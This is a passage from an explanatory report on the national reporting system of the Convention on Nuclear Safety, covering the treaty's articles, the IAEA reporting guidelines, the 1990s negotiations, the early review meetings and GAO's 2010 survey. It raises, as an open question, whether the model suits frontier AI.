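# National reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety: the content guidelines, how states use them, and whether they suit frontier AI

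## What the Convention requires states to report

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a treaty on the safety of civil nuclear power plants. A diplomatic conference in Vienna adopted it on 17 June 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident, and it entered into force on 24 October 1996. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) acts as its secretariat. By April 2026 the Convention had 98 members, called Contracting Parties, according to their *Summary Report* (2026). These were 97 states and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Only 37 of the 98 had nuclear power plants, including those under construction or permanently shut down.

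The Convention obliges each party to take certain steps for the safety of its plants and to submit a National Report on those steps, normally every three years. The other parties read the report, send questions about it and discuss it at a review meeting. The treaty has very little on what a National Report should contain, but the parties have agreed on guidelines (INFCIRC/572) that suggest what to write about each article of the treaty. The current version is the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding National Reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2025).

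It is an open question whether guidelines of this kind would suit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The obvious alternative is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. It uses pledge-and-review, meaning that each state sets its own commitments but must follow binding procedures when reporting on them. The Convention is nearly the reverse, since it imposes the same duties on every party and leaves the content of the reports largely to advice. Which model is better for national reports on frontier AI depends a good deal on what the nuclear guidelines recommend and how states have used them.

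### What the treaty covers and who does what

The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) applies only to nuclear installations. Article 2 defines a nuclear installation as "any land-based civil nuclear power plant" under a party's jurisdiction, together with facilities on the same site that store, handle or treat radioactive material and directly serve the plant's operation. The definition excludes research reactors and reactors on submarines or barges. A plant that has stopped producing power still counts as an installation until all the fuel has been permanently removed from the core and safely stored, and the regulator has agreed to a decommissioning programme.

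Both halves of that definition have caused difficulty. With new reactor types on the way, the parties concluded in April 2026 that they needed to discuss which reactors should count, and they asked the meeting's presidency to consider making time for it in the next cycle. The words about jurisdiction have caused a sharper dispute, because reporting on an installation is in effect a claim to it. Russia has tried to report on the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, which its forces occupy. The UK government rejected the attempt in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) and held that only Ukraine may report on the plant.

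The treaty places every obligation on the state. The state must have a regulatory body that grants licences and regulates plants from siting to decommissioning, and must keep that body effectively separate from any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. It must also ensure that the licence holder, which runs the plant, bears the prime responsibility for the plant's safety. The IAEA's role is clerical. Under Article 28 it convenes and services the meetings and passes documents between the parties, but the treaty gives it no power to inspect plants or grade reports.

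Articles 6 to 19 set out the safety obligations. Article 6 requires a state to arrange safety reviews of plants that already existed when it joined, ensure that operators make the necessary improvements, and plan to shut down any plant that cannot reach an acceptable level of safety. Articles 7 to 9 cover the law, the regulator and the licence holder. Articles 10 to 16 cover matters common to all plants, including money, staffing, human error, safety assessment, radiation doses and emergency plans. Articles 17 to 19 cover siting, design, construction and operation.

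Most of these articles require each party to "take the appropriate steps to ensure" some result, and they set no technical values. Article 15, which is typical, requires states to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable and to let no individual receive more than the dose limit, but each state prescribes its own limit. Readers therefore can't check a National Report against a number in the treaty. If the report gives the figures, they can check whether the state has a limit, what it is, and whether the plants have kept to it.

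### The duty to report

Article 5, a single sentence, requires every party to submit for review, before each review meeting, "a report on the measures it has taken to implement each of the obligations" of the Convention. Because the report must cover each obligation, a state cannot write at length about emergency planning and skip the independence of its regulator. The 61 parties that have no nuclear power plants must also report, although the guidelines expect much shorter reports from them, mainly on their laws, their regulator and their emergency plans. Article 5 does not specify how long or detailed a report must be, or what evidence it must include.

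In practice the regulator usually writes the report. The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024), the secretariat's handbook for parties, assigns the drafting to the regulatory body, with the involvement of the licence holders. The NRC, the American regulator, worked with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, on *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). ASNR's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) explains that the French regulator coordinated contributions from others. This arrangement makes sense because the regulator knows the plants, but it also means that the regulator normally drafts the state's account of whether the regulator has enough money, staff and independence, as Article 8 requires. Foreign regulators will read the report, which is the treaty's main check on this self-assessment.

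The parties review one another's reports at meetings established by Articles 20 and 21. Article 20 entitles each party to a "reasonable opportunity" to discuss the others' reports and seek clarification of them, and it allows the parties to split into sub-groups to do so. Article 21 allows no more than three years between meetings. The parties met that limit from 1999 to 2017, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented the 2020 meeting. They merged it with the following one in March 2023, which left a gap of nearly six years. After the April 2026 meeting, they scheduled the next for April 2029.

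Article 22 required the parties to adopt, by consensus, rules of procedure, a date for submitting reports, a process for reviewing them, and guidelines on their "form and structure". The parties may revise these arrangements by consensus at later review meetings. Besides the reporting guidelines, they adopted the IAEA's *Guidelines Regarding the Review Process Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (INFCIRC/571), which cover how they question and discuss the reports, and its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Rules of Procedure and Financial Rules* (INFCIRC/573). The current versions of all three documents date from 6 March 2025.

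The parties have a mandate to write guidelines on the "form and structure" of national reports, but they have used it more broadly. Although the guidelines cover matters such as page numbers and paper size, most of their text concerns content, such as the laws, statistics, assessments and programmes a state might describe under each article. This mismatch has little legal significance while the guidelines are only advisory. It would matter more if someone tried to make them compulsory without amending the treaty.

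Article 25 largely determines what the public learns of a meeting. It requires the parties to adopt, again by consensus, a public document on the issues they discussed and the conclusions they reached. A single party can therefore block a sentence it dislikes, and the April 2026 document gives some idea of what all the parties will accept. It names the thirteen parties that had submitted no National Report and the eleven, including China, that had submitted one late. On the war in Ukraine, it records that "one Contracting Party" could only partially fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict, but it does not name the country in that passage.

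Article 27 preserves each state's right under its own law to protect personal data, commercial secrets and information about national security or the physical protection of plants. It also makes the content of the debates at review meetings confidential, but it has no express rule on whether the National Reports are. Under the secretariat's handbook, they are confidential in principle, to encourage frank discussion. Since the seventh review meeting in 2017, however, the secretariat has published each report within 90 days after the meeting unless the state concerned objects.

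No article attaches a penalty to a missing or thin report. Article 29 refers disagreements about the treaty to a meeting of the parties for consultation. The preamble uses the phrase "incentive Convention", and NTI, an American non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risks, notes in its overview that the treaty has no verification provisions. Some states openly breach the Article 5 duty to report. Six parties neither reported nor attended in 2002, and thirteen did not report in 2026, when the membership was much larger. None of the thirteen has a nuclear power plant, so the other parties would have learned least from their reports. Iran is a harder case because it has not joined the Convention and so owes no report. NTI described it in 2013 as the only country operating a nuclear power plant outside the Convention, and it was still not a party in April 2026.

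### Which rules bind and which advise

A National Report can draw on norms of three different ranks, and they are easy to confuse because the IAEA publishes all of them.

The treaty obligations are legally binding between the parties, and a party can withdraw only on a year's notice. Changing them requires a formal amendment, which takes effect only once three quarters of the parties have ratified or otherwise accepted it, and only for the parties that have accepted it.

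The IAEA safety standards have a separate legal basis, the agency's founding Statute. Tonhauser (2009), then head of the agency's nuclear and treaty law section, describes them in *IAEA Technical Standards Setting* as a hierarchy of Safety Fundamentals, Safety Requirements and Safety Guides. The agency's Board of Governors approves the Fundamentals and the Requirements, and its Director General issues the Guides. By 2009 there were more than 200 such standards. They bind the IAEA in its own operations and in projects it assists, but not member states, which may choose to write them into national law.

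An IAEA safety standard can become binding when another agreement adopts it. For example, Tonhauser explains that the IAEA's regulations for transporting radioactive material form the basis of international rules for carrying dangerous goods by air, sea, road and rail. The Convention does not make the IAEA's standards for power plants binding in this way. The negotiators deliberately chose a preamble that commits the parties to the application of "fundamental safety principles for nuclear installations rather than of detailed safety ...". The treaty's obligations rest largely on principles from a 1993 IAEA publication, *The Safety of Nuclear Installations*, but the parties' duties do not change when the IAEA revises a standard.

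The reporting guidelines only give advice on how to write a report. Under the 2025 IAEA text, each party has the right to submit a report in the "form, length and structure" it believes necessary. The items under each article are "useful examples" of what a party "might address", and if an item is read as extending a treaty obligation, "the text of the Convention prevails". The word "mandatory" appears once, for what a new party must report under Article 6 about its existing plants. A party "could" refer in its report to the safety standards' Fundamentals and Requirements.

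The guidelines are advisory, but they can still put some pressure on states. At the review meeting, a sub-group of parties writes up its findings on each National Report, using a template that includes a question on whether the report covers the topics in the guidelines. A state that omits a topic breaks no law, but it may have to explain the omission to other regulators in Vienna.

Tonhauser goes further and argues that states have sometimes taken up non-binding instruments more readily than treaties. His example is a voluntary code of conduct on radioactive sources, such as those used in hospitals and industry. The IAEA's members adopted it in 2003, and 94 states had made a political commitment to it by 2009, while only ten joined the Convention over the same period. This comparison overstates the code's relative appeal, because few obvious candidates were left to join the Convention. By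 NTI's count, it already had 55 parties in April 2005, including every state that then operated nuclear power plants. A political commitment to the code also doesn't prove that a state has carried it out.

### One entry in the guidelines: incidents under Article 19(6)

Article 19(6) is a convenient specimen of how the treaty and the guidelines fit together. The treaty's part is a single clause: each state must take appropriate steps to ensure that licence holders report incidents significant to safety to the regulatory body "in a timely manner". Under that clause the guidelines list six items for the National Report:

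- the state's arrangements and regulatory requirements for reporting such incidents to the regulator
- the criteria and procedures for reporting them, and for reporting "other events such as near misses and accidents"
- statistics of reported incidents for the past three years
- how licence holders and the regulator document and publish events
- the state's policy on using INES, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from level 1 (an anomaly) to level 7 (a major accident such as Chernobyl)
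- what the regulator does to review and control all this.

The treaty clause covers reporting within one country, from the operator to the regulator. It does not mention near misses, publication or the event scale, and it leaves "significant to safety" undefined. The guidelines cover all of these, but only as matters for a state to describe, and do not oblige it to collect near misses or publish anything. A state whose regulator keeps operators' reports confidential could fully answer the item on publication by saying so, though other parties could then ask why.

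The number of incidents a country reports depends on its criteria for counting them. If one country counts 40 incidents in three years and another, with a similar number of reactors, counts 400, the second may run its plants badly, or its regulator may simply want reports of every faulty valve. A foreign reader cannot tell which without seeing each country's criteria. Even with the criteria, the totals are a poor basis for ranking countries because the guidelines set no common threshold. The totals are more useful for following one country from report to report, provided that its criteria have not changed.

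The National Report is also too slow to serve as a warning. An incident that happens just after a state submits one report can be three years old before it appears in the next report's statistics. A separate treaty, the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, provides for warnings.

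## 1986 to 1994: why the treaty has reports and no technical standards

After the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, governments first agreed on how to respond to accidents. They adopted two conventions within five months (Flakus and Johnson, 1998, *Binding Agreements for Nuclear Safety*). The Notification Convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border. The Assistance Convention deals with emergency help. Neither covers how a state designs, runs or inspects its reactors. Cameron (1988), in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, considered the two treaties a considerable achievement but thought they showed how determined states were to keep national control of nuclear matters.

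Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, later contrasted nuclear safety with the control of nuclear weapons. States that had committed to peaceful use had to accept international verification, but on safety the agency could only recommend codes and offer advisory visits. By 1994 one of its advisory services had helped the operators of 56 plants in 27 countries.

The collapse of the Soviet bloc made this arrangement look inadequate. The nuclear lawyer Patrick Reyners, in a chapter of Sexton Nick and Burns's *Principles and Practice of International Nuclear Law* (2022), recalls that the state of nuclear safety there shocked Western governments, which responded with a large programme of technical and economic aid. In September 1991 Germany's environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, proposed a safety convention at an IAEA conference. The conference concluded that states should enforce safety mainly at national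 level, but that all governments also needed to adopt an "integrated international approach".

Jankowitsch and Flakus (1994), both on the IAEA's staff, describe the negotiations in *International convention on nuclear safety*. A small group of experts met in December 1991 and advised that a convention should emphasise general principles and procedures over technical details. A larger group, open to all IAEA members, then held seven meetings between May 1992 and February 1994 under a Canadian regulator, Zygmund Domaratzki. At the first meeting, 90 experts from 45 countries agreed to base the main obligations on a draft IAEA document of safety principles, and to have the parties report to one another. After that, anyone who wanted binding technical standards had to argue against what the group had already agreed.

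### Who wanted more

The IAEA's records of the June 1994 diplomatic conference show that some governments wanted technical standards. Austria wanted mandatory minimum standards drawn from the agency's codes, with the IAEA acting as a regulator, much as it did in verifying peaceful use. Turkey also wanted detailed standards. It was disappointed that the article on radiation merely reflected existing national dose limits, and hoped that later meetings would introduce international limits. Nigeria asked for specific safety standards in the near future. None of the three had an operating nuclear power plant, so they would have gained protection from other countries' accidents without upgrading any plants of their own.

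Standards had some support in the United States too. In March 1994 Senator Graham introduced a resolution that called for effective standards for the design, construction and operation of plants, and for a ban on exporting nuclear power technology to countries that did not abide by the convention.

States also disagreed about which facilities the treaty should cover. Egypt, India and Iran wanted it to include military installations, while Sweden, Norway and Spain wanted radioactive waste included. The American delegation replied that civil power plants posed the greatest risk because of the amount of radioactive material and stored energy they contain. The experts had settled the question in May 1993 by limiting the treaty to civil power plants, on the understanding that governments would start work on a waste treaty. The preamble records that promise, and states adopted the waste treaty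 in 1997.

Those who wanted military plants included got no such promise. NTI notes that India repeated its position in a declaration when it signed the Convention. Finland had suggested that states voluntarily apply the Convention's principles to all their nuclear activities, including military ones, without having to report on them. At the end of the conference, Finland and Sweden pledged that in their own countries they would apply the principles to more than power plants, and they urged others to do the same.

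### Why most governments refused standards

Stoiber, who directed the NRC's international office, gave the American reasons in a memorandum, *Status of the International Nuclear Safety Convention (INSC)* (1994). He argued that detailed technical provisions would intrude on each government's responsibility to regulate its own industry. Brazil's delegate likewise told the conference that the Convention should not infringe on its parties' sovereignty, and that their consultations should encourage safety through education, without compulsion or punishment.

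Stoiber also wrote that no state had been willing to accept a multilateral regulator. Three weeks later, Austria told the conference that it would have favoured one, so Stoiber had overstated the case, or at least missed a government that had given up on the idea.

There was also a technical objection. India's delegate pointed out that most safety problems have no single solution, and that two countries can reach the same objective with different engineering. A detailed rule written for one type of reactor could be useless or harmful for another. National rules also differed in design, and Stoiber explained that the text had to accommodate many governments with different legal systems and nuclear programmes.

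Standards also go out of date. Blix noted that codes had the advantage over treaties of taking effect without lengthy ratification. Turkey's delegate acknowledged that the international radiation standards she had requested might be updated before the parties came to consider them. If the treaty had contained a dose limit, each revision would have needed a formal amendment, and neighbouring countries could have ended up with different limits if only one of them accepted the amendment.

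The old Soviet-built reactors were probably the most pressing reason for leaving out technical standards. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1993), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, explained that the draft avoided binding technical standards and took a more encouraging approach to win wide support, particularly from countries whose Soviet-designed reactors lacked basic safety features. According to Stoiber, some governments feared they would be "automatically in violation of the convention at the moment we sign." With strict standards, they would have had to either stay out or join in breach of the treaty.

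American officials wanted these countries to join the treaty. Heltemes (1994), in *Open Ended Working Group (OEWG) Meeting Seven on an International Nuclear Convention*, reported to the NRC that the United States wanted about 20 of the 30 states with operating plants to ratify before the treaty took effect. With fewer, it might have taken effect without any former Soviet or developing countries. The conference set the requirement at 22 ratifications, including 17 from states with at least one reactor that had sustained a chain reaction.

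Some governments also lacked the money to upgrade their plants. Ukraine told the conference that it intended to improve its plants but could not fund the work until its economy stabilised. Pakistan wanted the countries that supplied reactors to be obliged to provide safety information, know-how and equipment throughout a plant's life. Iran warned that without such help some states might have to shut their plants.

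Eighteen countries, including Brazil, China, India and Pakistan, proposed adding technical cooperation to the treaty's objectives. Heltemes reported that industrial countries had already resisted making cooperation a duty, and had said that any such duty would have to depend on non-proliferation commitments and national law. The final text mentions safety-related technical cooperation only as an objective, and only "where appropriate". Industrial countries were thus as reluctant to accept binding obligations to pay for safety as the others were to accept binding standards.

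### How the wording settled the dispute

The preamble commits the parties to the application of principles "rather than of detailed safety standards". In the same paragraph, the parties recognise that international safety guidelines exist, are "updated from time to time", and can provide guidance on current ways of achieving a high level of safety. The bargain therefore gave supporters of standards a mention of the guidelines in the treaty, but only as advice.

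The compromise appears in the articles as the phrase "appropriate steps", which is in thirteen of the fourteen safety articles. Under Article 16, for example, each state must take appropriate steps to ensure that plants have routinely tested emergency plans. If an operator skips a test, the state has not necessarily broken the treaty. That depends on whether the state did enough to make operators carry out the tests, for instance by requiring them in the licence and sending inspectors. The treaty needs reports in large part because it has no technical standards and does not define what is enough, so each state has to describe what it did and other states have to judge whether that was adequate.

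The exception is Article 7, under which each state "shall establish and maintain" a legal framework with licensing, inspection and enforcement. Article 8 also requires a regulator with adequate powers, staff and money, but it requires only "appropriate steps" to make the regulator independent. On the whole, the treaty's requirements are stricter for institutions than for engineering.

Some of the vagueness dates from the conference itself. The draft of Article 19(6), on reporting incidents to the regulator, gave no time frame. Australia proposed "as soon as is reasonably possible", and the conference adopted the looser "in a timely manner".

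The old reactors mattered most in Article 6, which covers plants that already existed. Its wording weakens as it moves from upgrading a plant to closing it. The state "shall ensure" urgent improvements, but plans to shut down a plant that cannot be upgraded only "should be implemented". The timing of the shutdown "may take into account" the country's energy situation, possible alternatives, and the social, environmental and economic impact.

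Turkey thought that a plant beyond upgrading should close at once, regardless of the economic or social consequences. Ukraine, which was still generating electricity at Chernobyl, proposed changing "may" to "shall", which would have required the timing of any shutdown to take the energy situation into account. Iraq wanted a right to inspect plants, as well as measures against states that failed to close unsafe ones. The conference accepted none of these proposals. A government could therefore keep an unsafe reactor running for some years by arguing that it had no other source of electricity, but it would have to make that argument to foreign regulators.

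### The incentive convention and its critics

At their second meeting, in October 1992, the experts agreed that the treaty should have an "incentive character". An incentive convention relies on reporting, peer pressure and states' shared interest in safety to bring about improvement without sanctions. Stoiber explained that the treaty was meant to help countries reach an acceptable international level, not necessarily to punish them for falling short. Jankowitsch and Flakus expected the reviews to set off a "learning and self-educating mechanism".

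Obligations this general arguably require very little, and Heltemes's report lends some support to that objection. He believed that American plants and regulations already complied with the draft, and that it would require no changes in regulations, practice, design or operation. In 1992 Finland had compared its rules with the IAEA principles behind the treaty and found that they complied in every case. If well-regulated countries had nothing to change, most of the benefit had to come from countries with weaker systems. Those countries also had the most to explain and the least money to spend, and the treaty could do little to them beyond exposing them to questions.

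The drafters replied that a stricter treaty would have been worth less because fewer states would have joined. Switzerland, which would propose a binding design standard after the Fukushima accident, told the conference in 1994 that the consensus was fragile and that an imperfect convention was better than none. Blix admitted that the practical difference between a binding convention and well-developed recommendations with follow-up enquiries was "perhaps not very great", but he thought governments felt considerably more committed to a treaty. He also argued that turning established norms into law was easier than creating "instant law".

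It is hard to say whether the drafters were right. Stoiber did not name the governments that feared being in breach, and the evidence that standards would have kept them out comes largely from American officials who were defending the draft. The wide membership by 2005 fits their account, but it does not show how many states would have joined a stricter treaty, such as one that set standards but gave states generous deadlines and help paying for upgrades.

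### What the Final Act said about reports

Because so much now depended on the reports, several governments were uneasy that the draft said so little about them. Israel told the conference that the treaty was not ready for signature, because states could not yet tell what reporting and review would cost. India wanted detailed international review only for plants where an accident could do significant harm across borders. Turkey hoped that the IAEA would draw up a standard report.

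The United States did not want the IAEA to have much of a role. Stoiber had heard that the agency might ask to check all reports for completeness and consistency, and he wrote that the American delegation would object to any such provision in the treaty or its accompanying documents. The delegation preferred to leave the question until after the treaty took effect.

Since March 1994, the United States and Brazil had been consulting representatives of some 30 countries on a short set of principles to serve as a stopgap. Belgium, Brazil, India, Israel and the United States submitted a version to the conference, which amended it and attached it to the Final Act, the formal record of the proceedings. The annex was expressly non-binding, but Syria still complained that governments had had no chance to consider it in advance.

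The annex recommended that a National Report address each obligation separately and "demonstrate" how the state had met it, with specific references to laws, procedures and design criteria. This goes further than Article 5, which requires only a report on the measures taken. Each party was to study all the reports in advance, and experts were then to discuss them at the meeting, looking for problems, uncertainties and omissions and concentrating on the most significant. They were also to consider the type of reactor and the likely radiological impact of an accident, a point the conference had added to the five countries' draft. To keep costs down, meetings were to be as short and infrequent as an effective review allowed.

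Another amendment weakened the annex. The five countries' draft required a state to set out remedial measures "where it cannot be demonstrated" that it had met an obligation. The final version requires this only when the state's own report "states" that it has not met one. Under the draft, a state that claimed to comply but offered poor evidence would have had to explain its plans. Now it can repeat the claim unless another party notices the gap and asks about it.

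## 1998 to 2010: the first guidelines and the first review meetings

The parties had replaced the temporary principles of 1994 with their own guidelines by April 1999, when they first met to review reports. Stoiber, whose memorandum had set out the American case against technical standards, chaired the informal group of experts that developed the guidelines. The IAEA issued them as a twelve-page circular on 8 October 1998. The first National Reports were due that month, so states presumably worked from an earlier draft of the guidelines.

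### What the 1998 guidelines suggested

According to the IAEA circular, the guidelines were meant to advise on "material which it may be useful to include" in a report, and each party kept the right to choose the form, length and structure. But the parties also recognised that an effective review needs reports in "as similar a format as possible, to aid comparison". They settled on a flexible approach, with no minimum or maximum length. A report should be full enough to permit "genuine evaluation" of how the state had implemented each obligation, but concise enough to be practicable to write and review.

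For each article, a state was to describe the situation and the results achieved, say how it had implemented the obligation, and set out any corrective measures it still needed, including cooperation with other countries. It was also to cover its plans for new plants. States without nuclear plants were to follow the same format for the articles relevant to them.

The 1998 guidelines were less demanding than the Final Act of 1994, which had recommended that states "demonstrate" how they had met each obligation. Under the guidelines, states were to "illustrate" how they had achieved the Convention's objectives and provide "a statement regarding implementation" of each article, which is much easier to write than a demonstration.

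The guidelines let a state describe its plants in general terms on most subjects, but they called for specifics under Article 6, which covers plants that already existed. A state was to list the plants where assessments had found significant corrective action necessary, and give the main results of those assessments and the programme for upgrading the plants or the timing of their shutdown. It was also to give its position on the further operation of each plant and explain how it had weighed safety against other considerations. A government that wanted to keep an old Soviet-built reactor running therefore knew fairly clearly what its neighbours expected it to explain.

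Other entries were much less detailed. The entry for Article 19, on the operation of plants, had only two items, the licensing process and "the steps which the Contracting Party has taken". The 1998 version had no equivalent of the current version's six items on incident reporting. States were to report their radiation dose limits and their efforts to keep exposure low, but the radiation entry did not mention the doses workers had actually received. The general part of the guidelines called for aggregated data showing trends in safety, but the parties named no common indicators, so each state could choose which trends to present. As a result, two reports could cover the same articles without giving comparable figures.

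### The 1999 meeting and Revision 1

American officials had high hopes for the review and told GAO that it would bring countries' safety practices before the "bar of world public opinion". GAO was more doubtful. A month before the first meeting, it testified to Congress that it could not tell how peer pressure would bring about change, whether the reports would contain enough information, or how much of the discussion the public would learn about.

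The parties met in Vienna from 12 to 23 April 1999. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear, Radiation and Waste Safety* (1999) records that 45 of the 49 parties attended. Bangladesh, Mali and Moldova neither submitted a report nor attended, and Singapore sent a report but no delegation. The United States had ratified the treaty only three days before the meeting, too late to take part as a full member. According to Lee's *U.S. National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1999), the American delegation submitted a report anyway and offered to answer questions on it informally.

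The parties divided into six Country Groups, each mixing large, small and non-nuclear states. After exchanging written questions, they spent six days discussing the reports in these groups. In their summary, the parties called the reports "in most cases of high quality". They also noted that their task was not to review individual plants, and that they had to rely on the accuracy and completeness of what each state told them. If a state left out something embarrassing, the others would discover it only if one of them knew enough to ask.

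The summary gives little detail on how the reports differed in form and more on countries' weaknesses, though it does not name the countries. Other parties had asked whether some countries' regulators were really independent and had enough money and staff. Most regulators appeared to act independently in practice, but in several cases the parties thought it desirable, or even necessary, to strengthen their independence in law. They also noted that some regulators paid their staff far less than the industry did. Several countries still had to make significant safety improvements to their plants, and some had trouble funding them.

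The parties dealt with gaps in the reports by listing what they would like to see next time. The list included:

- the legal and practical status of each regulator
- whether safety upgrades had kept to their original schedule, and if not, why
- trends in collective radiation doses and in releases from plants
- how well the containment of existing plants would cope with severe accidents
- improvements made as a result of emergency exercises.

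These requests were more specific than many entries in the guidelines. The request on doses, for example, was for results, while the guidelines on that topic mainly covered rules. But the parties put the requests in the summary of the meeting, so a drafter who read only the guidelines would have missed them.

The parties also amended the guidelines, and the IAEA dates Revision 1 to 15 October 1999. It added a chapter in which each state was to reflect on the review. According to the IAEA text, the state should explain how far the discussions and comparisons with other countries had revealed "strong features in its current practices", areas for improvement and major challenges. The change fits what the parties had written in April, when they described the first meeting as a baseline for observing improvements at later meetings. A state still chose which of its weaknesses to mention, but mentioning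 none in this chapter would look odd.

### From 2002 to 2008

More than 400 people attended the second meeting in April 2002, up from 150 at the first, and the number of questions tripled. But the Contracting Parties complained in their summary that some reports did not clearly identify what had changed in response to the issues raised in 1999, so some Country Groups had to spend extra time finding out. Several reports also arrived late, a few of them too late for anyone to prepare written questions.

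The meeting took place seven months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many parties were worried about terrorism against nuclear plants. But they kept the subject out of the Country Groups because security was outside the treaty's scope and the information was too sensitive to discuss there. A country's report could therefore meet everything expected of it in the review without covering terrorism, perhaps the most discussed threat to its plants at the time.

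Revision 2 of the guidelines followed in September 2002. The opening of its Chinese edition, the IAEA's *《核安全公约》国家报告细则* (2002), still describes the guidelines as advisory and lets each party choose its own format. The general considerations add a separate point on the reports that states submit to later meetings, an area in which the 2002 meeting had found the reports weak.

The guidelines that GAO described in 2010, before the next revision appeared in April 2011, differed from the 1998 text in at least two other ways. They recommended the IAEA safety standards as guidance on meeting the treaty's obligations, and they had an appendix of voluntary practices for making reports public.

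Fifty-one of the 56 parties attended the third meeting in April 2005, according to Scoop's *Meeting On Nuclear Power Plant Safety Ends At UN Atomic Agency*. India had just ratified, which closed the largest gap in the treaty's coverage. In 2002, 20 of the world's 448 power reactors were outside the treaty.

Some of the old problems remained at the fourth meeting, in April 2008. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report of the 4th Review Meeting of the Contracting Parties* (2008), the parties again had to remind one another to identify actual changes since the last meeting. Reports again arrived too late for questions. The parties now described "many" of the reports as high quality, where in 1999 and 2002 they had written "most", but they adopt these summaries by consensus, so a change of one word may not mean much. They also found that in some countries the separation between the regulator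 and the promoters of nuclear energy "may not be fully effective", nine years after they had first raised the matter.

The following figures combine the meeting records with GAO's counts of what states had published on the IAEA's public website.

| Meeting | Parties | Submitted a report | Attended | Published the report | Published answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 49 | 46 | 45 | 23 | 3 |
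| 2002 | 53 | 47 | 46 | 28 | 11 |
| 2005 | 56 | not stated | 51 | 30 | 6 |
| 2008 | 61 | 57 | 55 | 26 | 5 |

None of the states that failed to report in 1999, 2002 or 2008 had a nuclear power plant. In 2008 Nigeria attended the review meeting without having submitted a report. Bangladesh, Moldova and Uruguay submitted reports but did not attend, so nobody was there to answer questions about their reports.

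### Changes to the review

The parties thought the treaty too difficult to amend, so they changed its procedures instead. In GAO's view, the most significant change was to let more countries ask questions. At first, only members of a Country Group could question a report during the discussion. Other parties had to submit questions in writing several months in advance. At least one group relaxed this rule in 2005, and by 2008 any party could question any other.

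The old rule had kept countries with large nuclear programmes from questioning each other face to face, though their regulators probably had the most expertise to offer one another. The parties ranked the nuclear countries by number of reactors and put the United States in the first group, France in the second, Japan in the third, and so on, so no two of the six countries with the most reactors were ever in the same group. The groups hardly changed from one meeting to the next.

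In 2008 the parties also decided to hold the organisational meeting for the next review 19 months in advance, instead of about seven, to give the officers longer to prepare. They moved the deadlines for reports and questions forward by a few weeks, and declared it good practice for states to publish their written answers and their presentations to the Country Groups.

*Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, a page on a German nuclear safety website, lists a first extraordinary meeting of the parties in 2009. The public record contains little about that meeting's decisions. GAO's account of the reforms, published in April 2010, covers the organisational meeting of September 2009 but not the extraordinary one. It describes proposals still under discussion, including more time for countries with new nuclear programmes, a quicker way to call special meetings after an accident, and more varied Country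 Groups.

### What GAO found in 2010

GAO carried out the main outside assessment of this period. It sent a web questionnaire to 64 parties between October and December 2009, and 32 completed it. It also interviewed representatives of 17 parties, nine of which had completed the questionnaire, so it heard from 40 parties. Of the 32 that completed the questionnaire, 19 had nuclear plants. GAO found that these 32 and the countries that had not replied had a similar mix of regions, sizes of nuclear programme and years of membership. It promised not to identify individual answers.

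Nearly all the respondents considered the Convention very or somewhat useful in strengthening safety, both in their own countries and worldwide. They most often credited the obligations to have effective laws and an independent regulator, and to write the National Report. Most said preparing the report had given them better opportunities to examine their own programme. NRC officials explained that regulators and operators had to think about even routine procedures because their peers would scrutinise the report. Three-quarters of respondents thought the reports had improved over the previous ten years, and more than half thought the Convention had "greatly" improved communication about safety.

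Almost half of the respondents said a lack of resources had limited their ability to write their report, and more than three-quarters said it had kept them from sending people to every Country Group. The groups met at the same time, so a small delegation missed most of the discussions. According to the NRC, some countries also lacked the staff to read other countries' reports and write questions.

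Half the respondents (more than half, according to GAO's conclusions) thought the Convention was less useful because it lacked performance metrics, meaning agreed measures of progress. GAO recommended that the US government encourage other parties to include metrics in their reports. It suggested the indicators of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body, as a model. These cover 11 areas, including unplanned automatic shutdowns and industrial accidents. The State Department generally agreed but warned that it might be difficult to find measures that meant the same thing across so many national programmes. This concern is reasonable, since the number of unplanned shutdowns also depends on a reactor's type and age, but it is a stronger reason to avoid ranking countries than to withhold the figures.

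Publication was another weakness. Only 26 states put their 2008 reports on the IAEA's public website, four fewer than in 2005. Eight countries that had published in 2005, among them Japan, South Korea and Belgium, did not publish in 2008. The parties exchanged more than 4,000 questions before the 2008 meeting, but very few published their answers, and only Slovenia and Switzerland had done so for all four meetings. These counts somewhat understate what was available, because some countries used their own websites. The NRC, for instance, issued its answers as an addendum to its *United States of America National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2001). In March 2010 GAO pointed out that the more recent American answers were missing from the IAEA's site, and they appeared there two days later.

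Most parties wanted the public to see more of the results, but about two-thirds opposed letting it observe the meetings. Some told GAO that confidentiality had made their reports more comprehensive. This may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it if the reports are unpublished.

GAO also noted that Iran, which was about to start its reactor at Bushehr, had not joined the convention. Russia, which was helping to build the reactor, told GAO that it might make further assistance conditional on Iran's joining. An IAEA mission recommended early in 2010 that Iran join.

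### How much the survey can prove

GAO's survey of participants is good evidence of what they find useful and where the process is failing them. The complaints about resources are particularly credible, because officials had little reason to invent them. The survey is much weaker evidence that the Convention made reactors safer. It asked how useful the Convention had been "in your opinion", and those best placed to reply were probably the officials who wrote the reports and attended the meetings in Vienna, who had some reason to think their work worthwhile.

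GAO's check on the countries that did not reply could not show whether they were less enthusiastic than those that did. The survey was also not entirely independent of the people it concerned. The United States must have been among the respondents, because they operated 404 of the world's 437 reactors and the United States had 104. The NRC, which represents the United States at the review meetings, had also reviewed the questionnaire. Although half the parties did not answer, the survey covered nearly all the plants the treaty was meant to make safer.

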